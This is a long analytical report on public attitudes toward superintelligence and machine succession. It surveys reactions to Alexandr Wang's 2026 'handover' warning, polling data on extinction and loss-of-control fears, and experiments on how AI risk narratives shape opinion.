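On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, whose company is spending heavily to build superintelligence, published his warning against a "handover". He had been struck by the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which Common Dreams still called unverified. According to The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*, *Scientific American* had reported that independent mathematicians considered the proof almost certainly valid. Wang argued that AI research is far less demanding than such a proof, so machines would soon automate that research and then improve themselves.

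This doesn't quite follow. A mathematician can check a proof without a laboratory, but a new way of training AI has to be tested on expensive chips, sometimes for weeks. Wang himself named "experimentation" among the remaining gaps, along with specialised know-how and "plumbing".

He also did not reconcile two of the views in his statement. TheWrap reported that he found it hard to imagine people controlling a machine that is a thousand times more capable than they are in every field, or one that improves itself without limits. Yet he strongly believed in a future in which everyone has more say over their own life. The two views are compatible if nobody builds such a machine. He said only that the industry would probably have to depart from its "default path", and The Free Press Journal noted that he did not say whether Meta was on that path.

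Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with the thrust of the essay but criticised Wang for not saying that Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so. Fithian thought the obvious alternative was to stop training new frontier models at once and negotiate an agreement with China. He suspected that Wang avoided it because it would take power away from people like himself.

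The next day Wang wrote that "this path is not inevitable", in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months and had signed an industry accord on superintelligence. He added that Mark Zuckerberg had called on all laboratories to use the vast majority of their computing power to serve customers rather than for machines that improve themselves. The proposal is at least specific, but a limit set as a share permits more self-improvement as companies' computing power grows. If a company may use a tenth of its computing power for self-improvement and its total grows tenfold, that tenth will equal its original total.

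Other critics wanted more than restraint by the companies. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, supported a temporary global pause and thought it defeatist to assume that China would refuse, since an existential risk threatens China too. Like many safety researchers, he shares Wang's forecast, but he treats it as a reason to pause, which Wang avoided doing.

The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein rejected the forecast, writing, "There is no risk superintelligence is coming." She saw the danger in "technofascists" who would use AI to rule. A ban on superintelligence alone would do little about that danger, because governments can use existing systems for mass surveillance and automated warfare.

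## What the public says about being surpassed or replaced, 2018 to 2026

Few pollsters have asked the public about machine succession. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reports one of the first surveys to go beyond general questions about AI. The British survey asked 1,078 people what they thought of eight stories about intelligent machines. The research firm GfK ran the online panel for the BBC, where Coughlan worked. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, funded Cave and Dihal at Cambridge.

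### Eight stories about AI

Cave and Dihal had earlier sorted the hopes and fears in English-language writing about AI into four pairs. In each pair, the fear describes what might go wrong if people pursued the hope. People who want to live forever may alter their bodies until they are no longer human. If machines do all the work, people may become unnecessary. A machine that satisfies every desire may make human company seem dull, and a country that builds intelligent weapons to protect itself may lose control of them. The survey described each hope and fear in one sentence and showed respondents all eight in random order, without labelling them as hopes or fears.

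| Story | What AI might do | Had heard it | Excited | Concerned | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality (hope) | Transform medicine so that we could live for ever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% | 28% |
| Inhumanity (fear) | Make us more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% | 30% |
| Ease (hope) | Do more tasks for us | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% | 5% |
| Obsolescence (fear) | Replace the need for humans | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% | 12% |
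| Gratification (hope) | Become the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% | 26% |
| Alienation (fear) | Become better company than people | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% | 25% |
| Dominance (hope) | Strengthen our military with smarter weapons | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% | 7% |
| Uprising (fear) | Let computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% | 16% |

Respondents answered on scales from 1 to 10. The table counts only scores of 1 to 3 and 8 to 10, so it leaves out the many people in the middle.

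The last story is the closest to machine succession, and nearly twice as many people thought it likely as unlikely. The researchers called it Uprising, but the sentence that respondents read described neither a rebellion nor what would happen to people, so the 45 per cent who were concerned may have been imagining different outcomes. Far fewer people expected to become more machine than human, which is roughly what Kurzweil promises. The merger was also the story the fewest people had heard.

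Cave and colleagues admit a problem with the wording of the Obsolescence story. They meant the story to be about jobs, but it also mentioned relationships and socialising, so some of the 51 per cent who were concerned may have been worried about loneliness rather than unemployment.

The researchers saw some evidence that people notice the fear behind each hope. Their sentence about the perfect friend describes nothing bad, but almost three times as many people were concerned by it as were excited. A general dislike of AI doesn't fit the results, because the sentence about Ease excited more than twice as many people as it concerned.

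About 62 per cent of respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. When asked why, some said that politicians and companies never listen. People who hold that view could still think that a government could stop AI if it wanted to. Others said that technology will advance "regardless if it's negative or positive". This is Vinge's claim of inevitability, though they had probably never read him.

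### American views in 2026

In June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. It found that 52 per cent were more concerned than excited, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned and 37 per cent felt both equally. Pew, whose main funder is a charity, the Pew Charitable Trusts, has asked this question since 2021, when 37 per cent were more concerned than excited. That share jumped from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, as ChatGPT became famous, and has hardly changed since, even though AI systems have improved enormously.

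*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, found similar stability over a few months. The survey covered 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, and most people took part in both waves. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years was 42 per cent in the first wave and 39 per cent in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Over the same months, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 per cent, so opinions about AI can evidently change quickly when the question is about something nearby.

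Annenberg also asked about 13 areas of life. Medical research was the only one where more people expected a positive impact than a negative one, by 57 per cent to 16. For jobs, 58 per cent expected a negative impact and 12 per cent a positive one. None of the questions mentioned extinction or machines in charge, so these polls don't measure how many people worry about either.

*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a University of Wisconsin survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025, covered questions closer to the arguments about transhumanism. Fifty-nine per cent agreed at least somewhat that using AI in science and technology will cross boundaries that should never be crossed, and 66 per cent agreed that it will let humanity push beyond its current limits. The two figures add up to 125 per cent, so at least a quarter of respondents agreed with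 both statements. These respondents may think, like Pope Leo, that some limits are worth keeping. They may also want AI to cure diseases but leave human nature alone, since the second statement doesn't specify which limits.

Sixty-four per cent also agreed that AI will make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not. But only 27 per cent thought it was wrong to create AI regardless of the benefits, while half disagreed. The university, a research institute and two foundations paid for the survey. One of the foundations, the John Templeton Foundation, is known for supporting research on science and religion, which may help explain why the survey asked about the boundary between what is human and what is not.

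### How the wording changes the answer

Several American polls in 2026 asked whether AI is good or bad overall, with very different results. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), from a project with Bentley University, reports whether people think AI does more harm than good. For *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Quinnipiac University Poll interviewed 1,397 adults by telephone in March and asked about AI's harm and good in their daily lives. YouGov (2026) asked about its effects on society in a poll for *The Economist*, also in March. The table adds Annenberg's summer question about the country.

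| Question | More harm, or negative | Equal | More good, or positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does AI do more harm or good? | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Will it do more harm or good in your daily life? | 55% | Not offered | 34% |
| What effects will it have on society? | 47% | 27% | 16% |
| What impact will it have on the US in ten years? | 39% | 35% | 18% |

Quinnipiac found a larger share of pessimists about AI than Gallup did, 55 per cent compared with 39 per cent, but it offered no middle answer. Among people who took a side, pessimists outnumbered optimists by more than four to one in Gallup's poll and by less than two to one in Quinnipiac's. One likely reason is that many people with mixed feelings choose the positive answer when there is no middle one. The polls also asked about different things, which may explain part of the gap.

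In October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) found that 47 per cent of 1,770 American adults expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on humanity, but only 32 per cent expected a mostly negative effect on their own lives. Questions about humanity will therefore tend to produce gloomier headlines than questions about people's own lives.

### Thinking extinction possible and worrying about it

The same poll, which YouGov conducted for Yahoo, produced the much-repeated finding that 53 per cent of Americans think it likely that AI will destroy humanity. Respondents rated five predictions, each of which might come true "at some point in the future":

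| Prediction | Very likely | Very or somewhat likely |
|---|---|---|
| AI will never surpass human intelligence | 22% | 61% |
| It will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 22% | 64% |
| It will help solve problems like cancer and climate change | 15% | 60% |
| It will become so advanced that humans can't control it | 25% | 63% |
| It will destroy humanity | 20% | 53% |

At least 24 per cent must have thought both that AI will never surpass human intelligence and that it will become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. These beliefs can both be true, since people fail to control many things less intelligent than themselves, but it is odd to hold both. It seems more probable that many respondents took "somewhat likely" to mean "I can imagine that". The published results for this question also show no "not sure" answers, although 13 per cent had chosen that option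 when the poll asked about AI's effect on humanity.

Two months earlier, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had asked 1,128 adult citizens to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. Nuclear war came first with 55 per cent, followed by climate change with 34, a pandemic with 26 and an asteroid with 22. Sixteen per cent picked robots or AI.

Extinction can happen only once, so the chances of its different causes can't add up to more than 100 per cent. Anyone who gives AI a better than even chance of wiping out humanity must think it more likely than any other cause, and should include it in a list of the three most likely causes. Far fewer people listed it than the 53 per cent who called extinction by AI likely. Most of the 53 per cent probably didn't mean that the chance was better than even. They may have meant that AI could kill everyone, or that it will ruin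 human life without ending it.

Neither question measures worry, since people can worry about things they think improbable. In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were, if at all, that AI will cause the end of the human race. 19 per cent were very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned, though at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people. In a late 2024 YouGov survey of 1,110 adults, reported by MarketingProfs, the share who were very or somewhat concerned had fallen from 46 to 36 per cent. The question itself introduces the idea of extinction, which probably raises the number who say "somewhat".

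In a 2026 YouGov survey of Americans, 41 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that some technology will end the human race. Far more were concerned about technology's effects on misinformation (84 per cent) and personal privacy (83 per cent).

Even a sincere belief in catastrophe may not change how people vote. In *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, an EA Forum discussion of AI polls, one commenter mentioned a survey in which over half of young people thought climate change had doomed humanity. But he saw no matching surge in support for Europe's green parties.

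### Superhuman AI and letting machines decide

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted in autumn 2025. It found that 64 per cent were against building superhuman AI, either at all or until someone has proved that it is safe and that people can control it. Only 5 per cent wanted it developed as fast as possible. Among a list of reasons against advanced AI, respondents gave the highest ratings to those about extinction, human enfeeblement and the concentration of power. The institute's summary singles out "replacement" and "extinction".

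The institute campaigns against the unchecked development of such machines. Three days after it published the survey, it released the call, signed by Hinton and Bengio, to prohibit superintelligence. This doesn't make the numbers false, but the institute chose the questions and wrote the descriptions of AI that people read first. The 64 per cent also doesn't separate people who would welcome a superintelligence once it was safe from people who never want one, which is the distinction that matters most here. Respondents rated reasons that the institute supplied, so the ratings don't show how many would have thought of replacement on their own.

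The public's view of handing decisions to machines is clearer, because pollsters have asked about particular decisions. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults. Fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or who goes first for medical treatment. Depending on the decision, between 45 and 54 per cent wanted no AI involvement.

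The Rutgers researchers used an online sample with quotas rather than a random one, and people who join online panels may be more comfortable with technology than most. In their survey, 72 per cent had used a major AI tool. A Pew survey of 5,119 adults found that 49 per cent use chatbots, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), though the Rutgers figure also counts people who have used a tool only once. If the Rutgers sample does lean towards AI users, its resistance to machine decisions is more striking.

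People may refuse because they think the machines are not good enough yet. In 2026, Americans still rated AI worse than people at every task covered by both Gallup's 2023 and 2026 surveys, although more now rated it about equal at driving and giving medical advice. Quinnipiac University Poll tried to remove this reason by asking people to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3 per cent would rely on the AI alone, while 81 per cent wanted both and 14 per cent wanted only the human. This is some evidence that people value human involvement for its own sake, as Weizenbaum did, but many of the 81 per cent may have expected two readers to catch more mistakes than one.

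### Other countries

Americans are unusually worried about AI. In early 2025 Pew Research Center asked people in 24 other countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about it. Half of Italians were mainly concerned, the same share as in the United States, but only 19 per cent of Indians and 16 per cent of South Koreans were. Most South Koreans said they were equally concerned and excited, rather than mainly excited.

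A survey by Google researchers found a similar divide before ChatGPT existed. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) covers 10,005 people in eight countries on six continents. Excitement was more common in India, Brazil and Nigeria, and worry in the United States, France, Canada and Australia. Google sells AI, but the word "worrying" in the title suggests the company wasn't looking for flattering results.

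People in Asia are less relaxed about AI when asked about weapons. *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode et al., 2024) surveyed the public in France, India, Japan and the United States. Respondents were unsure and knew little about AI weapons, but they leaned towards a negative view of them and mostly supported regulating them.

In 2016, before the current AI boom, the British Science Association found that 36 per cent of the British public saw AI as a threat to humanity's long-term survival, according to Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016). More recent British research has concentrated on the present. Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) draws on a survey, partly paid for with public research money, that asked 3,513 UK residents in November 2024 about eight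 uses of AI. In that survey, 72 per cent said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with the technology. A government could act on that answer more easily than on a fear of extinction, but it is little evidence of whether people think machines should replace humans.

### Attitudes to merging and uploading

In November 2021 Pew asked 10,260 American adults about brain chips that would let people process information far faster. Fifty-six per cent thought widespread use of the chips would be bad for society, and 13 per cent thought it would be good. Seventy-eight per cent said they would not want one themselves. Altman's "best scenario" and Kurzweil's merger both depend on people wanting something like this, although opinions might change if the chips worked and people saw others around them using them.

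Most of what psychologists know about attitudes to mind uploading comes from Michael Laakasuo and colleagues in Finland. In 2018 they published four studies in which 952 participants read a short story about a scientist transferring his mind and judged how wrong it was. Whether the mind went into a computer, an android or a chimpanzee made little difference to their judgments, which depended more on their own traits. People who were easily disgusted by sexual matters, or who cared about purity, condemned uploading more strongly, and people who knew a lot of science fiction or were more anxious about death approved of it more. A further study in 2021 linked approval to Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others for one's own ends.

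Their later paper *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* looked at beliefs about life and death. People who believed in an afterlife, and those who felt most strongly that they matter in the universe, were the most likely to condemn uploading. The feeling of mattering made the biggest difference among people unsure whether there is an afterlife. The paper concludes that people with less reason to worry about dying are more hostile to the technology, but leaves open why.

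Perhaps uploading attracts people who lack another answer to death, which would fit O'Gieblyn's account of finding in Kurzweil the promises she had given up with her faith. Or perhaps believers think the soul can't be copied, and so regard the procedure as a kind of suicide. The studies measured how strongly people approved or disapproved, in samples that did not represent any country's population, so they can't be used to estimate what share of the public would upload.

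### The question that pollsters have not asked

No major polling organisation seems to have asked whether humans should give way to machines. Existing polls show that many people fear this outcome and very few want machines to make important decisions now. Most people would presumably reject the idea, but the size of the minority in favour is unknown.

The wording of a poll question about machines replacing humans would matter even more than usual, because people's views on extinction seem to depend on how good they think the future would be. In 2019 Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Only 23 per cent of one group thought the step from 80 per cent to everyone was worse than the step from nobody to 80 per cent. In another group, who read that humanity would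 otherwise go on to a wonderful future, 77 per cent thought so. A question that described blissful, conscious machines might therefore get a very different answer from one that mentioned only that humans would die out.

A fair survey question would also have to distinguish expecting machines to replace humans from approving of it, and say whether the remaining humans would live out their lives in peace. Even then, a small share in favour would be hard to interpret, because 3 per cent of respondents picked a zombie apocalypse in YouGov's poll on the causes of extinction. If 3 per cent favoured machine successors, all of those answers might be insincere.

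## Whether the story changes attitudes: experiments and media studies, 2018 to 2026

Most people have come across stories in which machines outgrow or replace their makers, and many fear that this will happen. The stories may cause the fear, but worried people may also seek out such stories, or something else may produce both. When ChatGPT became famous, Americans grew more worried about AI while newspapers printed more warnings about it, and researchers can't tell from the timing alone whether people were reacting to the warnings or to the chatbot. To separate these explanations, they have to assign people at random to read or watch different things.

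### Four ways a story could work

Critics and researchers have proposed four routes from the story to the attitude:

1. Fiction supplies the images people reason with. Someone who has never met an intelligent machine thinks of the Terminator.
2. News repeats what company leaders say, so their forecasts become everyone's.
3. Talk of inevitability makes people feel that action is useless, as O'Sullivan and Rushkoff both suspect.
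4. Talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now.

These four routes would not all affect people in the same way. A film about murderous robots should make viewers want to resist, while the message that nobody can stop the machines should make them give up. None of the routes leads directly to the belief that humans ought to give way. Researchers have tested the claim about extinction and present harms most thoroughly.

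### Extinction and present harms

In 2023 *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, notes that the *Washington Post* ran a similar piece a week later.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

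Hoes and Gilardi had three groups each read five news headlines with the opening lines of the stories. The first group's headlines presented AI as a threat to human existence, the second's dealt with present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's described benefits. A fourth group read nothing. To keep the style consistent across the groups, Hoes and Gilardi asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

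All participants then rated problems that AI might cause. In the February experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked how capable AI was of causing each one. They realised that this question mixed up how likely a problem is with how bad it would be, so in May they asked about likelihood and impact separately. In June they asked all three questions.

The table shows how far the extinction headlines moved the average rating compared with reading nothing. The last column gives the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted this probability because they tested 69 hypotheses, enough to produce three or four false alarms at the usual threshold of 0.05.

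| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.005 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.005 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms within ten years | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
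| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If talk of extinction distracted people, the figures for present harms should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, though only one convincingly. The seventh, the May result for impact, is negative but narrowly missed the threshold. The June experiment did not reproduce it, and its figures are precise enough to make a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely. A large distraction effect on individual readers therefore looks improbable, at least in the minutes after reading.

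The extinction headlines made catastrophe seem more plausible, but by only 0.28 points, or 7 per cent of the length of a five-point scale. People in the June experiment still thought AI more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

In the blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a writer who takes extinction seriously accepts the result but objects that Hoes announced it with the phrase "sci-fi doom". If the phrase reveals a bias, it is against the people her result supports, which makes the result a little easier to trust. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones.

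*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, distinguishes individuals' worries, which can all be rated ten out of ten, from public attention, which is limited by front-page space and parliamentary time. It counts Hoes and Gilardi's result against the idea that individuals become distracted, but leaves open what happens to funding, regulators' attention and the public agenda. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure well-documented harms.

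The claim about institutions also has weak points. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines one version, in which talk of extinction creates hype, hype brings investment, and this distracts from present harms. ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the alarm. More investment also need not distract from present harms, since AI companies have shown strong concern about immediate harms that might damage their brands. Settling the matter would require comparing what newsrooms, funders and governments did before and after the warnings, which experiments with headlines cannot do.

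### What a longer warning does

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a model "thinks", changes opinions. They gave Americans packets of articles to read and tested them on the contents. Among 718 people, they found that the human terms had little or no effect on opinions.

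Another 97 people read what the researchers called the "Doomsday" packet, excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks, including a warning that AI may soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. These readers became more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. Their opinions about machines replacing human workers hardly changed. The result was inconclusive for their views on whether humans will lose control of AI, the topic closest to machine succession.

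Hou and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data on AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times as probable if opinions had changed as if they had not. For safety testing the factor was only 37. The researchers also asked different safety testing questions before and after the reading, which may explain part of that change. They compared the Doomsday readers' answers with the same readers' earlier answers, but not with those of a matched group that read nothing.

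In March 2026 Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, warned an audience at Harvard about AI in a talk of about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at the university, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience had another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the views of 89 of the roughly 180 people present. Before and after the event, they estimated how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment, if companies carry on largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

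| Had heard the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Kept it | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| At expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

It makes sense that an argument has the most effect on people who are new to it. After an hour on the subject, the newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose the most. The 20 per cent in the last row is only two people, so it is weak evidence about experts.

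This was an unusual audience. The average attendee arrived thinking that disaster was about as likely as not, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 per cent. The study had no comparison group, and the speaker co-wrote the paper. Some attendees may also have felt they ought to give a higher number after such a talk, even anonymously.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting campaigns because people avoid thinking about death, are bad at imagining exponential growth and can't see themselves in the story. Their test of messages on 1,063 people supported talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, instead. The researchers work for advocacy and communications groups, which have good reason to find out what works. But people who respond well to a message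 in a survey may not go on to join a campaign.

### Images from films

Fiction supplies many of people's images of AI. *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018) quotes a study in which most people, when asked for their impressions of the term "AI", described watching science-fiction films. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* cites a 2016 CBS poll in which only 19 per cent of respondents had seen none of several films about AI, such as *The Terminator*. It also cites a survey in which 58 per cent got information about AI from films, television and social media, but social media carry news as well as fiction.

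The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, published with Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in December 2018, argues that portrayals of AI affect research, regulation and public confidence. According to the report, English-language stories tend to give AI a human body and to be either utopian or catastrophic. This is partly because studios prefer films that resemble earlier successes, and a world in which nothing goes wrong makes a dull plot. One researcher analysed more than 100,000 film subtitles and found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring theme in films about AI.

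The report compares AI with earlier technologies. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, promised nuclear electricity "too cheap to meter", and people were still citing the promise decades later as an example of hype. Fear may have done some good by encouraging nuclear engineers to take safety seriously. These cases are useful, but the report draws on four workshops with more than 150 experts rather than on experiments, so its statement that stories have "real world effects" is informed opinion.

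*Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), the press release for a Royal Society report, mentions both the Terminator and Doraemon, a robot cat who befriends children in Japanese fiction. Differences in fiction may not explain why attitudes to AI vary between countries, because countries also differ in many other ways, including how fast their economies are growing and how much people trust their governments.

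Comparing viewers within one country doesn't show whether films change their attitudes. In 2018 the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter reported that Americans who had watched a larger number of frightening films about armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The films may have turned viewers against such weapons, or people who already disliked the idea may have chosen films that confirmed their fears.

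*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) avoids this problem by assigning people the descriptions they read. In its experiments, participants read about an AI and then about its working day. In one experiment, some participants read that an AI called Corion had feelings, emotions and moods, while others read a matching set of facts. Describing an AI as sentient made people give it more moral consideration, while describing it as autonomous did more to make it seem threatening. A story about a machine with feelings could therefore make people more willing to accept Page's claim that digital minds matter, but accepting that claim is very different from agreeing to make room for them.

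Most famous films about intelligent machines would, if they affect viewers at all, turn them against machine successors. Audiences of *The Terminator* side with the humans. Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001), however, ends two thousand years in the future with gentle machines and no living people. Randomly assigning people to watch one film or the other would tell us more about attitudes to machine succession than comparing people who like science fiction with people who don't.

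### What the news prints

There is good evidence that companies shape news about AI. J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at Oxford's Reuters Institute studied eight months of coverage in six British news outlets in 2018. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements, and about 12 per cent mentioned Elon Musk. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

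The tone of AI coverage has varied. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* cites an analysis of the *New York Times* by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, which covered the thirty years to 2016 and found consistently more optimism than pessimism about AI. The analysis also found growing worry about losing control of AI towards the end of that period. After ChatGPT appeared, Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins examined British headlines from early 2023 and found that "impending danger" was the most common theme. Headlines are usually more dramatic than their articles, so comparing the two studies may exaggerate the change.

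*WHO and artificial intelligence* instead divides stories into "strong" ones, about superintelligence, the Singularity or AI as a force that will transform everything, and "weak" ones, about particular applications. It reports that strong stories dominate academic writing and public debate. This is compatible with the optimism in the *New York Times*, because a strong story can be hopeful or frightening. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, most of the experts interviewed thought that the dominant stories came from the imagination of science-fiction writers and not from the state of the technology. If so, the influence of fiction is hard to separate from that of news, because an executive talking to a journalist may be repeating ideas from novels they have both read.

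Studies like these show what newspapers print and whom they quote, but not what readers believe afterwards. A reporter may also quote an executive to disagree with him. Hoes and Gilardi showed that headlines can move opinion slightly. An experiment lasting a few minutes can't show whether the effects of hundreds of headlines a year add up to a large change, or whether each effect fades before the next headline arrives.

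### Whether inevitability makes people give up

Much less evidence supports the claim that talk of inevitability makes people passive. The Royal Society's workshop on climate change suggested that stories about distant dangers can leave people feeling powerless, but this was based on the experience of scientists and communicators. Many Britons do feel powerless over AI, but that feeling could come from politicians ignoring them rather than from stories about the Singularity.

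*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) examines a related question. In one of its studies, 303 people made choices in three imagined situations, such as a decision about an interview. For each person, one situation involved a prediction by an AI, one involved a prediction by a human expert, and one involved no prediction. The paper's conclusion is in its title. Someone who treats a forecast of her own choice as settled may well do the same with a forecast about the world. The two cases differ, though, because she can prove a prediction about herself wrong by changing her mind but can't stop AI that way.

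The Harvard event offers a little evidence against fatalism. As people's estimates of the chance of disaster rose, the share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority also rose, from 93 to 96 per cent. However, Soares was arguing that people should stop the machines, so his audience heard a remedy along with the warning.

The anthropologist Beth Singler has found something similar in communities that expect AI to transform the world. *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Singler and Watts, 2024) compares AI to a movement awaiting the end of the age, as Geraci does. *Insights from Current Research on the Entanglements of AI and Religion* (Singler and Eiviler) reviews Singler's work on apocalyptic and religious language about AI. In earlier fieldwork, she attended a two-day transhumanist conference in Britain and followed discussions on LessWrong, the rationalists'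 main online forum. At the conference, one speaker described a future without suffering and told the audience, mostly students and young academics, that writing journal articles was not enough. Singler concluded that prophecies about AI are also calls to action.

Singler's most striking example is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment that a LessWrong member posted in 2010. He suggested that a future superintelligence might punish everyone who knew it was possible but did not help to build it. Yudkowsky banned the topic, saying the post had caused some readers psychological damage, and the ban helped to make it famous. Years later, one Twitter user gave the Basilisk as a reason not to have children. Singler also collected reactions to a 2018 video of a humanoid robot jumping over obstacles, many of which mentioned the computer network from the *Terminator* films. Some of the reactions were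 clearly jokes, and people who post about robots are a self-selected group, so it is hard to tell how common real fear is.

Believing that a machine is inevitable may therefore affect people differently depending on what they can do about it. An engineer can join the company building it, but a call-centre worker has no such option and may give up. The same story could then motivate one group and discourage the other, and an average across both might show no effect.

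### How to test the claim that humans should give way

None of the experiments described here included the question of whether humans should give way to machines. A researcher could put that question to people after randomly assigning each of them one of four versions of an article to read. All four would forecast that machines will surpass people. One would add nothing else, one would add that nobody can stop this, one would add the successionists' argument that such machines would be worthy heirs, and one would add both claims.

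| | No argument for approval | Machines as worthy heirs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about inevitability | Forecast only | Forecast and approval |
| Nobody can stop it | Forecast and inevitability | All three |

A fifth group would read an article of the same length on another topic. Afterwards, all participants would say whether machines will surpass people, whether governments could prevent it, whether people would lose control, and whether it would be good for machines to replace humanity once everyone now alive had lived out their lives. Participants could also donate part of their payment to a campaign against superintelligence, since giving up money is better evidence of conviction than a survey answer.

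The most interesting comparison is between the two versions in the first column, neither of which argues that succession would be good. If readers who are told that nobody can stop it also approve of it more, then the claim of inevitability is producing acceptance without giving a reason for it. Insincere answers would matter less than in a poll, because each group should contain about the same number of them and their effects would cancel out in the comparison.

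The experiment would need a fairly large sample. If 10 per cent approve after reading the forecast alone and 15 per cent after reading that it is inevitable, the researcher needs about 700 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. To allow for a third dropping out before a second round of questions a month later, she has to start with about 1,050 per group, or 5,250 in all, which is about half the number who took part in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

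She could send some participants a new article every week to see whether the effect builds up. She could also repeat the experiment in countries such as India and South Korea, where fewer people are mainly worried about AI. Because people normally choose what they read, she could ask all participants which article they would pick before assigning them one at random. This would show whether the successionist case persuades people who would not have chosen to read it, or only those already attracted to it.

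Reading an article is very different from living with powerful machines. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) proposes experiments that simulate future technologies and measure how people behave in different versions of the future. For example, a group might let an AI make its shared decisions for a week, then vote on whether to take them back. Rahwan and colleagues admit there are serious doubts about whether such experiments reflect real behaviour. They also can't simulate extinction, and a vote that people can repeat the next week doesn't show how they would treat a permanent handover.

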